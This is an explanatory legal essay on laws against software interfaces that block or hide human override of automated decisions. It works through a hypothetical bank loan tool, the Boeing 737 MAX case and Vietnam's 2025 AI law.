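# Legal prohibitions on AI interfaces that block or hide human override of automated decisions

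## The designs in question and the terms needed to judge them

Banks, employers, hospitals and public offices use software to make or recommend decisions about people, and they usually have someone available to intervene. Overriding the software means disregarding, changing or reversing its output, or stopping the system. An interface can prevent an override in several ways. The override button may do nothing, the warning that would have prompted someone to press it may be missing, or the maker may advertise a human control that nobody has in practice.

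The law on such interfaces is recent and scattered. A few statutes directly ban the obstruction of human control. Most address it indirectly, through duties of human oversight, rights to have a person review a decision, bans on manipulative interfaces, or ordinary rules against false claims. Human oversight here means the arrangements that let people monitor an automated system, understand its output and override it. Which rules apply depends on details about who was at the screen and what that person could do there.

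### A bank's loan tool

A hypothetical bank buys a loan-decision tool from a software vendor whose brochure assures buyers that "humans stay in control". The tool scores each applicant for a consumer loan on income and payment history and proposes "grant" or "refuse". A loan officer opens the case on a reviewer screen, and the letter to the applicant goes out once the officer presses "Confirm". The "Change decision" button beside it is grey and does nothing. The screen used to show a warning for low-confidence scores, but an update removed it.

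An officer who notices that the tool has misread a self-employed applicant's income cannot correct the error. The officer can leave the file unconfirmed, but that only keeps the applicant waiting.

These examples show three separate faults, though all could be described as the lack of a real human in the process. The dead button obstructs intervention, the update removed a warning, and the brochure misrepresents the tool as controllable. Each fault can occur without the others.

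### Obstruction, missing warnings and false claims of control

Four conditions for effective oversight help distinguish the faults. An operator needs a means of intervening, the information to evaluate the system's decisions, the agency to depart from them, and intentions that suit the role. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) takes these conditions from work by Sterz and colleagues. It is published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. The dead button deprives the loan officer of a means of intervening, and the missing warning of information. The brochure takes nothing from the officer but misleads other people about which of these the officer has.

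Interfaces that obstruct human override usually make it harder rather than impossible. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. *Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Privacy International, describes IPIC's design using documents the group obtained through freedom of information requests. Officials must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The Home Office, as quoted by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff may accept or reject them, and that there are no targets for either.

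Both accounts can be true, since Privacy International objects to the extra work of rejecting a recommendation and the Home Office replies that rejection is possible. An organisation that wants to learn from its overrides needs a record of them, so requiring reasons is not wrong in itself. The problem is requiring them only for rejections, which makes agreement the quicker way through a backlog. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed with the regulator on 18 August 2025, covers the handling of migrants' data by IPIC and a second tool.

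Managers can also obstruct overrides, even when the interface does not. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Client advisers had the authority to change the category. According to the EDPS, heavy workloads, poor training and a lack of clear guidelines hindered them, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Testing only the advisers' controls would not have revealed the prohibition.

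When a warning is missing, as it was after the bank's system update, the officer's button may still work but go unused because nothing flags the file that needs it. *Recital 73* of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for mechanisms that help an overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes confidence scores beside each output and a review of the oversight arrangements whenever the system changes, since an update can make the operators' earlier training obsolete.

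The loss is serious because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the Act is the first piece of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The size of the effect varies with the task, but it can be large. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans; the bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

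Still, a vendor may have an honest reason to drop a warning. Officers may have learned to click past it, and extra information does not always improve judgment. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with the help of machine recommendations. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited, easily understood explanation. The experiment tested explanations rather than warnings, so it bears only indirectly on the loan tool. It does suggest looking at what replaced the warning before condemning its removal, and on the bank's screen nothing did.

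The brochure's language already has a name. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word, modelled on "greenwashing", for language that shows a system in the best possible light and leaves out uncomfortable facts. They suggest asking what effect the "human in the loop" has on the decision and whether anyone has evidence of that effect. Where the human has no evident effect, they regard the phrase as probable humanwashing. The brochure fails that test because an officer who can only confirm or stall does not control the decision in any sense a buyer would recognise.

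Brochures also carry some legal weight. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the AI Act's list of definitions, counts promotional and sales material among the places where a provider specifies a system's "intended purpose". The vendor's promise is therefore part of the evidence of how it meant banks to use the tool. Withdrawing the sentence would cure the misrepresentation, but the button would still do nothing.

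### Who holds which role

Legal duties depend on a party's role, and several statutes define the roles in the same way. A provider is the firm or person that puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its professional work. Here the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, however, a deployer that puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market counts as its provider. If the bank sold the tool to its branches and customers as its own product, it could be responsible for the design of the screen as well as its use.

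High-risk systems are systems that a statute singles out for stricter duties because of the harm they could do. The loan tool is one. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a system that uses payment behaviour and income to score a person's creditworthiness, to support a decision on consumer credit. The EU's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because legislators have moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Essential Services Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

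The overseer is the person whom the deployer assigns to watch the system and override it if necessary. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) give reason to doubt the bank's likely claim that the loan officer fills this role. They distinguish a gate, where the process produces no decision until a person acts, from a switch, where the process runs by itself and a person can prevent or change the outcome. They see oversight as a switch, and add that the overseer must be prepared and in a position to use it.

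The loan officer is a gate, since no letter goes out until the officer presses "Confirm". But the officer can delay a refusal and cannot turn it into a loan. Baum and Laux point out that someone who must approve every decision, and does so without real judgment, does not become an overseer by clicking. This habit, usually called rubber-stamping, can set in even where every button works, and the bank's screen lets the officer do little else.

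An auditor can find out which position a reviewer holds by leaving a test file untouched. If the letter goes out anyway, the reviewer was at most a switch, and the auditor next has to check whether the reviewer had time and a working control to stop it. If the letter doesn't go out, the reviewer is a gate, and the auditor still has to check whether the reviewer could have sent a different letter.

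The last role is the affected person, someone whose rights, money, job or safety the decision affects. The EU's list of definitions does not include the term. The *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from Vietnam's National Assembly, defines it broadly enough to include organisations and people whom a system affects only indirectly. In the loan case, the obvious affected person is the applicant.

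### The officer's override and the applicant's route to a human

The officer and the applicant each need a way to get a decision changed, and the two ways are easy to confuse. The officer works inside the bank and usually overrides the decision before it takes effect. The applicant is outside the bank, doesn't see the reviewer screen, and needs someone to contact after a refusal.

Different laws protect the officer and the applicant. The AI Act's oversight rules concern the officer. The provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, as the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, and the deployer must assign competent people to oversee it. The applicant's protection comes mainly from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When an organisation relies on a contract or the person's consent to make a solely automated decision, Article 22, in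 *CHAPTER III Rights of the data subject*, gives that person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

The bank could fix either route and leave the other broken. It might make "Change decision" work but still print no contact details on the refusal letter. Or it might run a complaints desk whose staff reverse bad refusals every week, while its officers still have only one working button.

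The officer and the applicant should also be considered separately, because an officer with a perfect override may not want to use it on the applicant's behalf. The EDPS summarises research for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which Gaudeul and colleagues ran field experiments with 1,400 professionals in human resources and credit lending. Participants were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

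Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it does not apply where a bank can show real human involvement. Wilson and colleagues observe that people may then know very little about a decision in which some human took part, and also lack the article's protection. The claim that "humans stay in control" can therefore both reassure buyers and support an argument that the applicant has no Article 22 right. Whether that argument succeeds depends on what the officer could actually do, regardless of what the brochure promised.

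The applicant may also meet a dark pattern, an interface design that deceives or manipulates users or obstructs a choice they want to make. For example, an online form might bury the request for human review under five menus. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2025) found no common definition of the term in EU law. The closest is in the preamble to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The text, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 67*, describes dark patterns as practices that distort or impair people's free and informed choices "either on purpose or in effect", so a design could qualify even if its designer did not intend that result.

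These rules protect platform users and consumers. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) describes a proposal that would extend a similar prohibition to every trader with an online interface, but would still protect only consumers. If a designer used the same trick on the loan officer's screen and the applicant's, only the applicant could rely on this branch of the law, because the officer is an employee at work.

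### Outright bans and design duties

An outright ban forbids the act of obstructing or disabling human control. A design duty requires the responsible firm to ensure that the system's design lets people oversee it. Vietnam's statute does both. It prohibits "obstructing, disabling, or falsifying" the mechanisms of human control, and it separately instructs providers of high-risk systems to design for human intervention.

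An investigator applying a ban asks what someone did to a control, while one applying a design duty asks whether an adequate control exists and gives much less weight to how the screen came to be as it is. Suppose the dead button worked when the vendor shipped it, and a manager at the bank switched it off to speed up the queue. The bank then disabled the control, and the vendor may have fully met its design duty. If the vendor instead never built any way to change a decision, that is among the clearest breaches of a design duty, but it is uncertain whether a ban on disabling controls applies, because nobody disabled anything.

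Some cases fall between these and are harder to judge. The vendor might supply a working override button that requires a supervisor's password, two forms and 15 minutes, when officers have four minutes per file. Someone could call that obstruction, but would have to argue about where ordinary procedure ends. The argument is shorter under a design duty, because the issue is whether officers can override the tool in their working conditions. The missing warning raises a similar doubt. Removing it was certainly an act, but a lawyer relying on a ban would have to show that a warning counts as part of the control. Under a design duty, the issue is whether officers can still tell a doubtful score from a sound one.

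For a ban, useful evidence includes a change log, a configuration setting or a manager's email that ties a person to the disabled control. A design duty calls for a demonstration of the screen with real officers and realistic files. Neither kind of rule directly covers claims made in the brochure, which fall under the law on misleading claims.

### The order of work

Anyone who has to judge an interface like the bank's can take the questions in this order:

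1. Who cannot do what? Name the person (officer or applicant), the act that the person cannot perform, and whatever stands in the way.
2. Which rule applies to that person and that obstacle: an outright ban, a design duty, a right to human review, a rule on dark patterns or a rule on false claims?
3. Does the interface, as people see and use it today, meet that rule?
4. Does the override work when real users try it on cases that the system has got wrong?
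5. What evidence would prove a breach, and against whom?

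## Why a blocked or hidden override conceals risk

There are three main arguments against interfaces like the bank's. Overrides show where a system goes wrong, so blocking them removes evidence of its errors. Leaving out a warning removes a person's reason to step in. And an override that exists only in name can shift blame for a bad decision to someone who could not have changed it. All three arguments need qualifying, and some limits on human control make people safer.

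### Overrides as evidence of error

When a loan officer overrides the tool's refusal and approves a loan, the bank's log records that a person thought the tool was wrong. Repeated overrides for self-employed applicants would help the bank notice that the tool has trouble assessing their income. While the "Change decision" button does nothing, the log stays empty, even if the tool misjudges one applicant in three.

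If the bank looked elsewhere for errors, it would mostly find loans that the tool should have refused, because those may later default. An applicant whom the tool wrongly refused never gets the loan, so the bank never sees the repayments that would have shown the mistake. Unless the applicant complains, an officer's override may be the only sign of it.

It does not follow that a bank with plenty of overrides has its errors under control. The override rate, the share of outputs that people change or reject, adds together good overrides and bad ones:

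override rate = (error rate × share of errors caught) + ((1 − error rate) × share of correct outputs wrongly overridden)

Suppose tool A gets 4 per cent of its files wrong. Officers catch 25 per cent of those errors and wrongly override 1 per cent of the correct outputs. The override rate is 0.04 × 0.25 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0196, or 1.96 per cent. Tool B gets 1 per cent of its files wrong. Its officers catch every error and also wrongly override 1 per cent of the correct outputs. Its override rate is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199, or 1.99 per cent.

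| Per 10,000 files | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 400 | 100 |
| Errors that officers catch | 100 | 100 |
| Correct outputs that officers wrongly override | 96 | 99 |
| Overrides in the log | 196 | 199 |
| Tool errors that stand | 300 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 396 | 99 |

A manager comparing the two logs would see almost no difference. Yet 3 per cent of tool A's decisions stay wrong because officers miss the error, while none of tool B's do. Checking whether each override was justified would not reveal this, because about half are justified with either tool. The missed errors are in the files that officers confirmed. To detect the difference, the bank would have to re-examine a sample of those files or insert seeded errors, which are cases with a known wrong output.

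The last row, however, shows that with either tool the officers introduce almost as many errors as they correct, so the total number of wrong decisions hardly falls. The log is still useful, because each justified override identifies a fault that the vendor could fix.

Making overrides harder lowers the recorded override rate without improving the tool. Suppose that tool A's officers must now fill in a form for every change, much as Home Office staff must explain every rejection, and that this halves both kinds of override. The rate drops from 1.96 to 0.98 per cent. Someone could present the drop as a sign of a better tool, although uncorrected errors have risen from 300 to 350. If the override button does not work at all, the rate is zero whatever the error rate, and the log looks the same as that of a perfect tool with careful officers.

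### The Boeing 737 MAX

An override can also work and leave no evidence if nobody records it. On 28 October 2018, the crew of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX flying from Denpasar to Jakarta struggled with an automatic system that kept pushing the aircraft's nose down. They stopped it by using cutout switches to cut electrical power to the part it was moving. The captain later logged several warnings but not the use of the switches. The next day, the same aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with a different crew, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigators, lists the incomplete log among the contributing factors, since neither the maintenance staff in Jakarta nor the second crew learned what had happened.

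The system was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing added because the MAX's larger engines and their position made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains that MCAS pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS could push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

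Pilots can normally interrupt an electric nose-down command by pulling back on the control column, but KNKT found that this function was disabled while MCAS was operating. Pilots could still trim the nose up with an electric switch, but this also reset MCAS, which could then activate again. The cutout switches did stop MCAS, after which the crew had to move the stabilizer by hand. The MAX therefore had a working override, but its pilots had to identify the fault before they knew to use it.

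Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals and the training. In March 2016, its managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, for permission to remove references to MCAS from the flight crew operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

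The commercial motive is clearer. Boeing had agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX for Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting record a warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing had also pointed regulators to the subsystem's successful performance in a military tanker. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) notes that the airliner's version had key differences that nobody told its pilots about.

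Pilots on more than 80 per cent of the fleet also lacked a working "AOA Disagree" alert, which was supposed to tell them when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. The alert did not work on these aircraft because the software tied it to an optional display. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing complained to its supplier about the fault in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and drafted a notice to airlines that it never sent. The manual Boeing gave Lion Air in August 2018 still explained how the alert was meant to work.

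On the flight that crashed, the two sensors differed by about 21 degrees. KNKT concluded that the missing alert made the failure harder for pilots to diagnose and for maintenance staff to trace, but it did not conclude that the alert would have saved the aircraft. The control column shook to signal a stall, and messages reported disagreements over speed and altitude. The investigators found that so many alerts hid the actual problem. The pilots lacked the one message that would have given them reason to doubt the sensor.

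Boeing argued that pilots did not need to know about MCAS because, if it malfunctioned, they would follow the existing procedure for a stabilizer that moves on its own. That procedure worked on the flight of 28 October, which gives the argument some support. But that flight's captain had discussed the replacement of a sensor with an engineer before departure, and a third pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening. The next day's crew had neither advantage, though the two crews also differed in other ways that may have mattered. Boeing's own testing gave further reason to doubt the argument. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator session one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic".

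After the Lion Air crash, Boeing maintained that it had been right to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people, and regulators grounded the aircraft. Boeing's revised MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once for each event, and never with more force than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column. Every MAX now comes with the alert that tells pilots when the sensors disagree.

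Congress changed the certification rules in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without direct pilot input (Office of Senator Cantwell, *Title V ACSAA Section By Section*). Airlines must receive the same information (Eno Center for Transportation, *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification*). Safety assessments of flight controls must consider realistic pilot responses to alerts (AVweb, *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*). The FAA may not certify a new airliner design unless it has a central alerting system that helps pilots tell warnings apart and prioritize them (House Transportation Committee Democrats, *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act Summary*, 2020).

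These provisions require the manufacturer to disclose a system that acts without the pilot and to stop assuming that pilots will respond perfectly when it fails, but none of them forbids such a system.

### The moral crumple zone

After both crashes, some commentators questioned the pilots' abilities, although the two captains had each flown more than 5,000 hours on 737s. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes such cases, in which people attribute responsibility to a human who had limited control over an automated system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

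Elish's older example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started, which made the accident worse. Headlines blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. Operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full throughout, so they misjudged it.

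Formal rules can also push blame onto the human operator. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Elish points out that when the handover goes badly, only the pilot can count as having failed under these rules.

The loan officer is in a similar position, because every refusal carries the officer's confirmation. If an applicant later proves that the tool misread an income, the bank can produce a log showing that a named employee reviewed the file and approved the result. Each entry would be accurate, but someone reading the log would wrongly conclude that the employee had made the decision. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes the same risk for employees who check automated dismissals. The reviewer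 becomes the legal author of a decision that a vendor's model and a threshold set by someone else had already settled. In medicine, *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) cites work by Ranisch and colleagues warning that both clinicians and patients may become scapegoats for the failures of opaque systems.

Kroll and colleagues criticise AI safety practice more broadly. They argue that measures such as monitoring after release and tools for interpreting a model leave operators and users to notice the risks, which shifts onto them a responsibility that belongs with the whole organisation.

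Elish acknowledges that moral crumple zones do not form around every automated system. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while showing the technician a reading of no dose. The press blamed the computer, and the manufacturer faced lawsuits. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and by the time the story became public, months of inquiry had already placed responsibility elsewhere.

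Elish also writes about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside, so her cases do not show that a court would hold a loan officer liable. The AI Act's oversight duties fall on the vendor and the bank, so the officer has more reason to fear a disciplinary hearing than a regulator. An officer who has a working button, a clear warning and enough time, but still confirms an obvious error, deserves blame. The argument applies where people are blamed for more than they could control.

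### Limits that protect people

Three Mile Island also complicates the view that a person should always be able to override a machine. A prominent local journalist said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone. A lockout on those pumps might have prevented the meltdown, but a proper gauge might have prevented it too.

Airbus builds such lockouts into its aircraft. In normal operation, the flight computer overrides any pilot input that would take the aircraft outside safe aerodynamic limits. Elish describes how this protection stopped working on Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the computer handed primary control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. All 228 people on board died. The computer would have blocked the fatal input if the protection had still been active.

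Flight 447 also shows the harm lockouts can do. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor more than they fly, and loss of skill may explain why they failed to make a standard recovery. The warnings also misled them. At extreme angles the computer rejected the sensor reading and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning came back. A designer who takes control away from people in ordinary conditions has to consider what they will be able to do when they get it back.

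Emergency braking is a simpler case, because it acts before a driver can. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, did not brake in time. The car was a Volvo whose own safety features were disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Had they been active, the car would probably have braked in time.

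A bank has less dramatic reasons for restricting overrides. An officer might approve a loan that the system refused to a friend, or reject sound applications from people of a certain background. In the field experiments described earlier, fairness carried little weight with the professionals who took part, which suggests that these worries are realistic. Requiring a second signature on some overrides would make both abuses harder.

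Recital 73 of the EU's AI Act, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for an enhanced check on certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified it, although the rule allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. This check guards against automation bias by slowing people down when they accept the machine's output. The Home Office's tool slows them down when they disagree. An extra step at that point makes the bias worse, unless the bank has some other danger in mind, such as fraud.

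### Telling a justified limit from concealment

Airbus's flight protection and Boeing's original MCAS could both act against the pilot's input, so that ability alone does not determine whether a system is acceptable. The two systems differed most clearly in what the pilots knew. On Flight 447, an alarm alerted the crew when the computer handed over control. MAX pilots had no indication that MCAS was active, and their manual did not mention it.

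A limit on override also needs a reason that someone outside the company could examine. Preventing a stall is such a reason. Boeing kept quiet about MCAS to avoid the cost of simulator training, which does not justify the silence. The bank would have to name the harm that its disabled override button prevents and show that a narrower restriction would not prevent it. Wanting to clear the queue faster would not be enough, since the bank could give that reason for removing any safeguard.

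Finally, somebody should be able to act when the limit itself is wrong. The revised MCAS can still push the nose down, but the pilots can always counter it. In a bank, that person can be someone other than the officer at the screen. Suppose a second bank greys out "Change decision" whenever the applicant is related to the officer. The screen shows the reason and names a colleague who can decide the case, and the log records the referral. The button looks the same as the first bank's, but it restricts only that officer, and the colleague can still correct the tool's mistake.

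Fraud controls make full disclosure harder, because a dishonest officer who saw exactly which pattern had triggered a lock would learn how to avoid it. The bank can reasonably withhold the trigger from officers as long as it tells them the lock exists and whom to call, and lets auditors see the rule and every case it has stopped. Unless auditors have that access, nobody can check whether the lock is catching fraud or just preventing corrections.

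## Checking for an outright ban on obstructing human control

Suppose an investigator learns that a manager at the bank switched off the "Change decision" button. The simplest case against the bank would rest on a law that directly forbids disabling human control. Such laws are rare, but Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in effect since 1 March 2026, includes this ban.

Article 7(4) of the law prohibits anyone from obstructing, disabling or falsifying the mechanisms through which people supervise, intervene in and control AI systems. The clause ends with the words "as prescribed in this Law". Article 7(5) forbids concealing anything that the law requires a firm to disclose, and erasing or falsifying mandatory labels and warnings.

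To prove a breach of Article 7(4), an investigator has to show that someone the law covers did one of these things to a mechanism it protects.

### What the three verbs cover

What the ban covers depends on the verbs in the original Vietnamese text, *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), from Quốc hội (the National Assembly). *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the government's news service, VGP, translates them as "obstructing, disabling, or falsifying", while Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 1)* uses "distorting" instead of "falsifying".

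| Vietnamese | English translations | A possible example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| *cản trở* | obstructing | Each override takes 15 minutes of forms, and officers have four minutes per file |
| *vô hiệu hóa* | disabling | Officers can press the button, but the system discards the change |
| *làm sai lệch* | falsifying, distorting | The system sends officers only the files that it is least likely to have got wrong |

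*Cản trở* means to hinder, so the ban may apply even if an override remains possible. The law does not specify how much hindrance is too much, so a bank cannot be sure whether ordinary precautions, such as requiring a second signature, are allowed. *Vô hiệu hóa* literally means to make something ineffective, which is broader than switching it off.

The choice between "falsifying" and "distorting" matters if the vendor shipped a button that never worked. "Falsifying" suggests that a sham control is enough to break the ban. The Vietnamese phrase means making a mechanism deviate from what it should be, which seems to require a real mechanism. The same verb appears in Article 7(5), where its objects are information, labels and warnings. Viet Nam News also translates it as "falsifying" there, which suits information better than a button.

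### Who can breach the ban, and whether intent matters

Article 7 applies to more than providers and deployers. The law covers agencies, organisations and individuals involved in AI activities in Vietnam, except activities that serve only defence, security or cryptography. It defines AI activities as research, development, provision, deployment and use. It therefore covers the vendor, the bank, the manager who gave the order and the engineer who carried it out. It also covers the loan officer, who counts as a "user" because they work directly with the system.

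A foreign vendor has more room to argue. Two drafts from October 2025 expressly covered effects in Vietnam. *DU THAO LUAT TRI TUE NHAN TAO v2.0* (2025), dated 6 October, included foreign activities that affected the market or users in Vietnam, wherever they took place. *DU THAO LUAT TRI TUE NHAN TAO v5.0* (2025), dated four days later, referred to activities affecting people, organisations or systems in Vietnam.

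The final law has no such test. A vendor that sells its tool to a bank in Hanoi still provides AI in Vietnam, but an engineer at a foreign parent company who disables a control from abroad could argue that the activity took place outside Vietnam. The 6 October draft would also have required every foreign provider of a high-risk system to appoint a representative in Vietnam. The final law requires only a contact point, unless the system must be certified.

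Article 7(4) does not mention intent, whereas Article 7(2)(b) bans deceiving people with fake or simulated persons and events only if the deception is deliberate, systematic and seriously harmful. The contrast suggests that someone can breach Article 7(4) by accident and without harming anyone, for example if an engineer's faulty update disables a mechanism by greying out the button.

A defence lawyer could reply that "obstruct" normally implies a purpose, and that nobody should face a penalty for an honest mistake. Article 29 reduces this problem because the sanction depends on the nature, severity and consequences of the violation. The investigator should still find out when the bank first knew about the fault, because if it knew in March and left the button broken until October, it can no longer call the fault an accident.

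### Mechanisms "as prescribed in this Law"

The closing words of Article 7(4) probably limit the ban to mechanisms that the law itself provides for. These mechanisms differ by type of system.

For high-risk systems, Article 14(1)(d) requires the provider to design the system so that people can supervise it and intervene. Article 14(2)(b) requires the deployer to keep human intervention possible during use. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) describes the government's Decree 142 as the first detailed guidance on carrying out the law.

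The decree took effect on 1 May 2026. Its Article 15 requires providers to design and maintain mechanisms for human monitoring and intervention, as Nam Dương explains in the newspaper article *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?* Deployers must establish and maintain such mechanisms while they use the system. Software alone is not enough, because someone must be watching the system and have permission to intervene. A manager who forbids officers to override it, as some managers did in Poland's employment service, could therefore breach the ban even if the override controls work.

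Public bodies have extra duties under Article 27. An AI system does not replace the authority of the official who makes the decision, and that official is responsible for reviewing the system's results. An agency must also prepare an impact assessment for high-risk systems and any others that significantly affect human rights, social justice or the public interest. The assessment must cover human supervision and intervention.

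The law requires much less for medium- and low-risk systems. Medium-risk systems are those that could mislead people who do not realise they are dealing with an AI system or its output. Their providers and deployers must be transparent and answer questions from the authorities. Providers and deployers of low-risk systems need only answer questions when there are signs of a violation or of an effect on someone's rights. Article 15 does not require a means of human intervention for either category.

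Suppose the bank also uses a low-risk tool to sort its incoming post, and a manager removes the clerk's option to move a letter to another pile. The best argument that this breaches the ban rests on Article 4(2), which sets the general principle that people must be able to control and intervene in all decisions and behaviour of AI systems. Article 7, in the same chapter, does not mention levels of risk, although the legislators wrote "high-risk" into many later articles. A briefing by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026), also treats human supervision, control and intervention as principles that AI systems must comply with.

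However, if Article 4(2) prescribed a mechanism for every AI system, the closing words of Article 7(4) would hardly limit anything. The principle also refers to an ability (*khả năng*) to intervene, while the ban refers to a mechanism (*cơ chế*). Article 10 adds that monitoring low-risk systems should not create unnecessary obligations.

Applying the ban to the post sorter would also have the odd result of penalising a firm that gave its clerks the option and later withdrew it, but not a firm that never offered it. Firms might then avoid adding optional controls. The narrower interpretation therefore seems better for minor tools. The manager could still be liable under Article 10(2), which makes deployers of any system, not just high-risk ones, responsible for its safety and integrity during use.

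### When a loan tool is high-risk in Vietnam

The same uncertainty could affect the loan tool, because Vietnam does not automatically treat credit systems as high-risk. The prime minister issued the list of high-risk systems in Decision 33 on 30 June 2026. Only listed systems carry the high-risk duties, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

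The list has 46 entries, two of them in banking. Rahmat Lim & Partners summarise the credit entry as covering AI used for credit scoring and automated decisions on granting or paying out loans "without independent approval by credit officers".

The bank will point out that an officer confirms every decision. That is a fair argument about loans the tool proposes to grant, since the officer can stop them by withholding confirmation, but not about refusals, which the officer cannot turn into loans. The bank could still argue that the entry concerns only loans it grants, and that an officer has independently approved each of those.

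A refused applicant would answer that a decision on granting credit can be a refusal. Tilleke & Gibbins give this answer some support, explaining that many systems are on the list only where their output is the sole basis for a decision, without meaningful human review. An officer who cannot change a refusal does not meaningfully review it.

If the applicant is right, the bank can't claim that its officers approve decisions independently, because the manager disabled the button they need to intervene. The tool therefore belongs on the list. The law requires listed tools to have a mechanism for human intervention, so disabling the button would also breach that requirement.

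The bank might also rely on timing, but this defence does not last long. While the button worked, the vendor could properly classify the tool as lower-risk, and the bank could adopt that classification. The law therefore arguably did not yet prescribe a mechanism for this tool on the day the manager switched the button off. But switching it off made the tool high-risk. Article 10(2) then requires the bank to work with the vendor to reclassify the tool, and for every further day that the bank leaves the button off, it obstructs a mechanism that the law now requires.

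Other entries on the list also depend on whether a human is involved. One covers AI in surgical robots that carry out treatment without medical staff confirming each relevant change of settings. Another covers systems that make final decisions on applications in ethnic and religious affairs without review by the competent authority. Such definitions give organisations a reason to keep a person in the process, but some may give that person only a nominal role.

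In Circular 53/2026, Vietnam's central bank classifies an AI system as high-risk if it automatically decides to grant credit of VND 50 million (a little under US$2,000) or more, according to Ánh Tuyết's *Quy định mới về AI ngành ngân hàng* (2026). Banks must have tools to monitor such systems continuously, according to VnExpress' *Ngân hàng phải giám sát liên tục với hệ thống AI* (2026).

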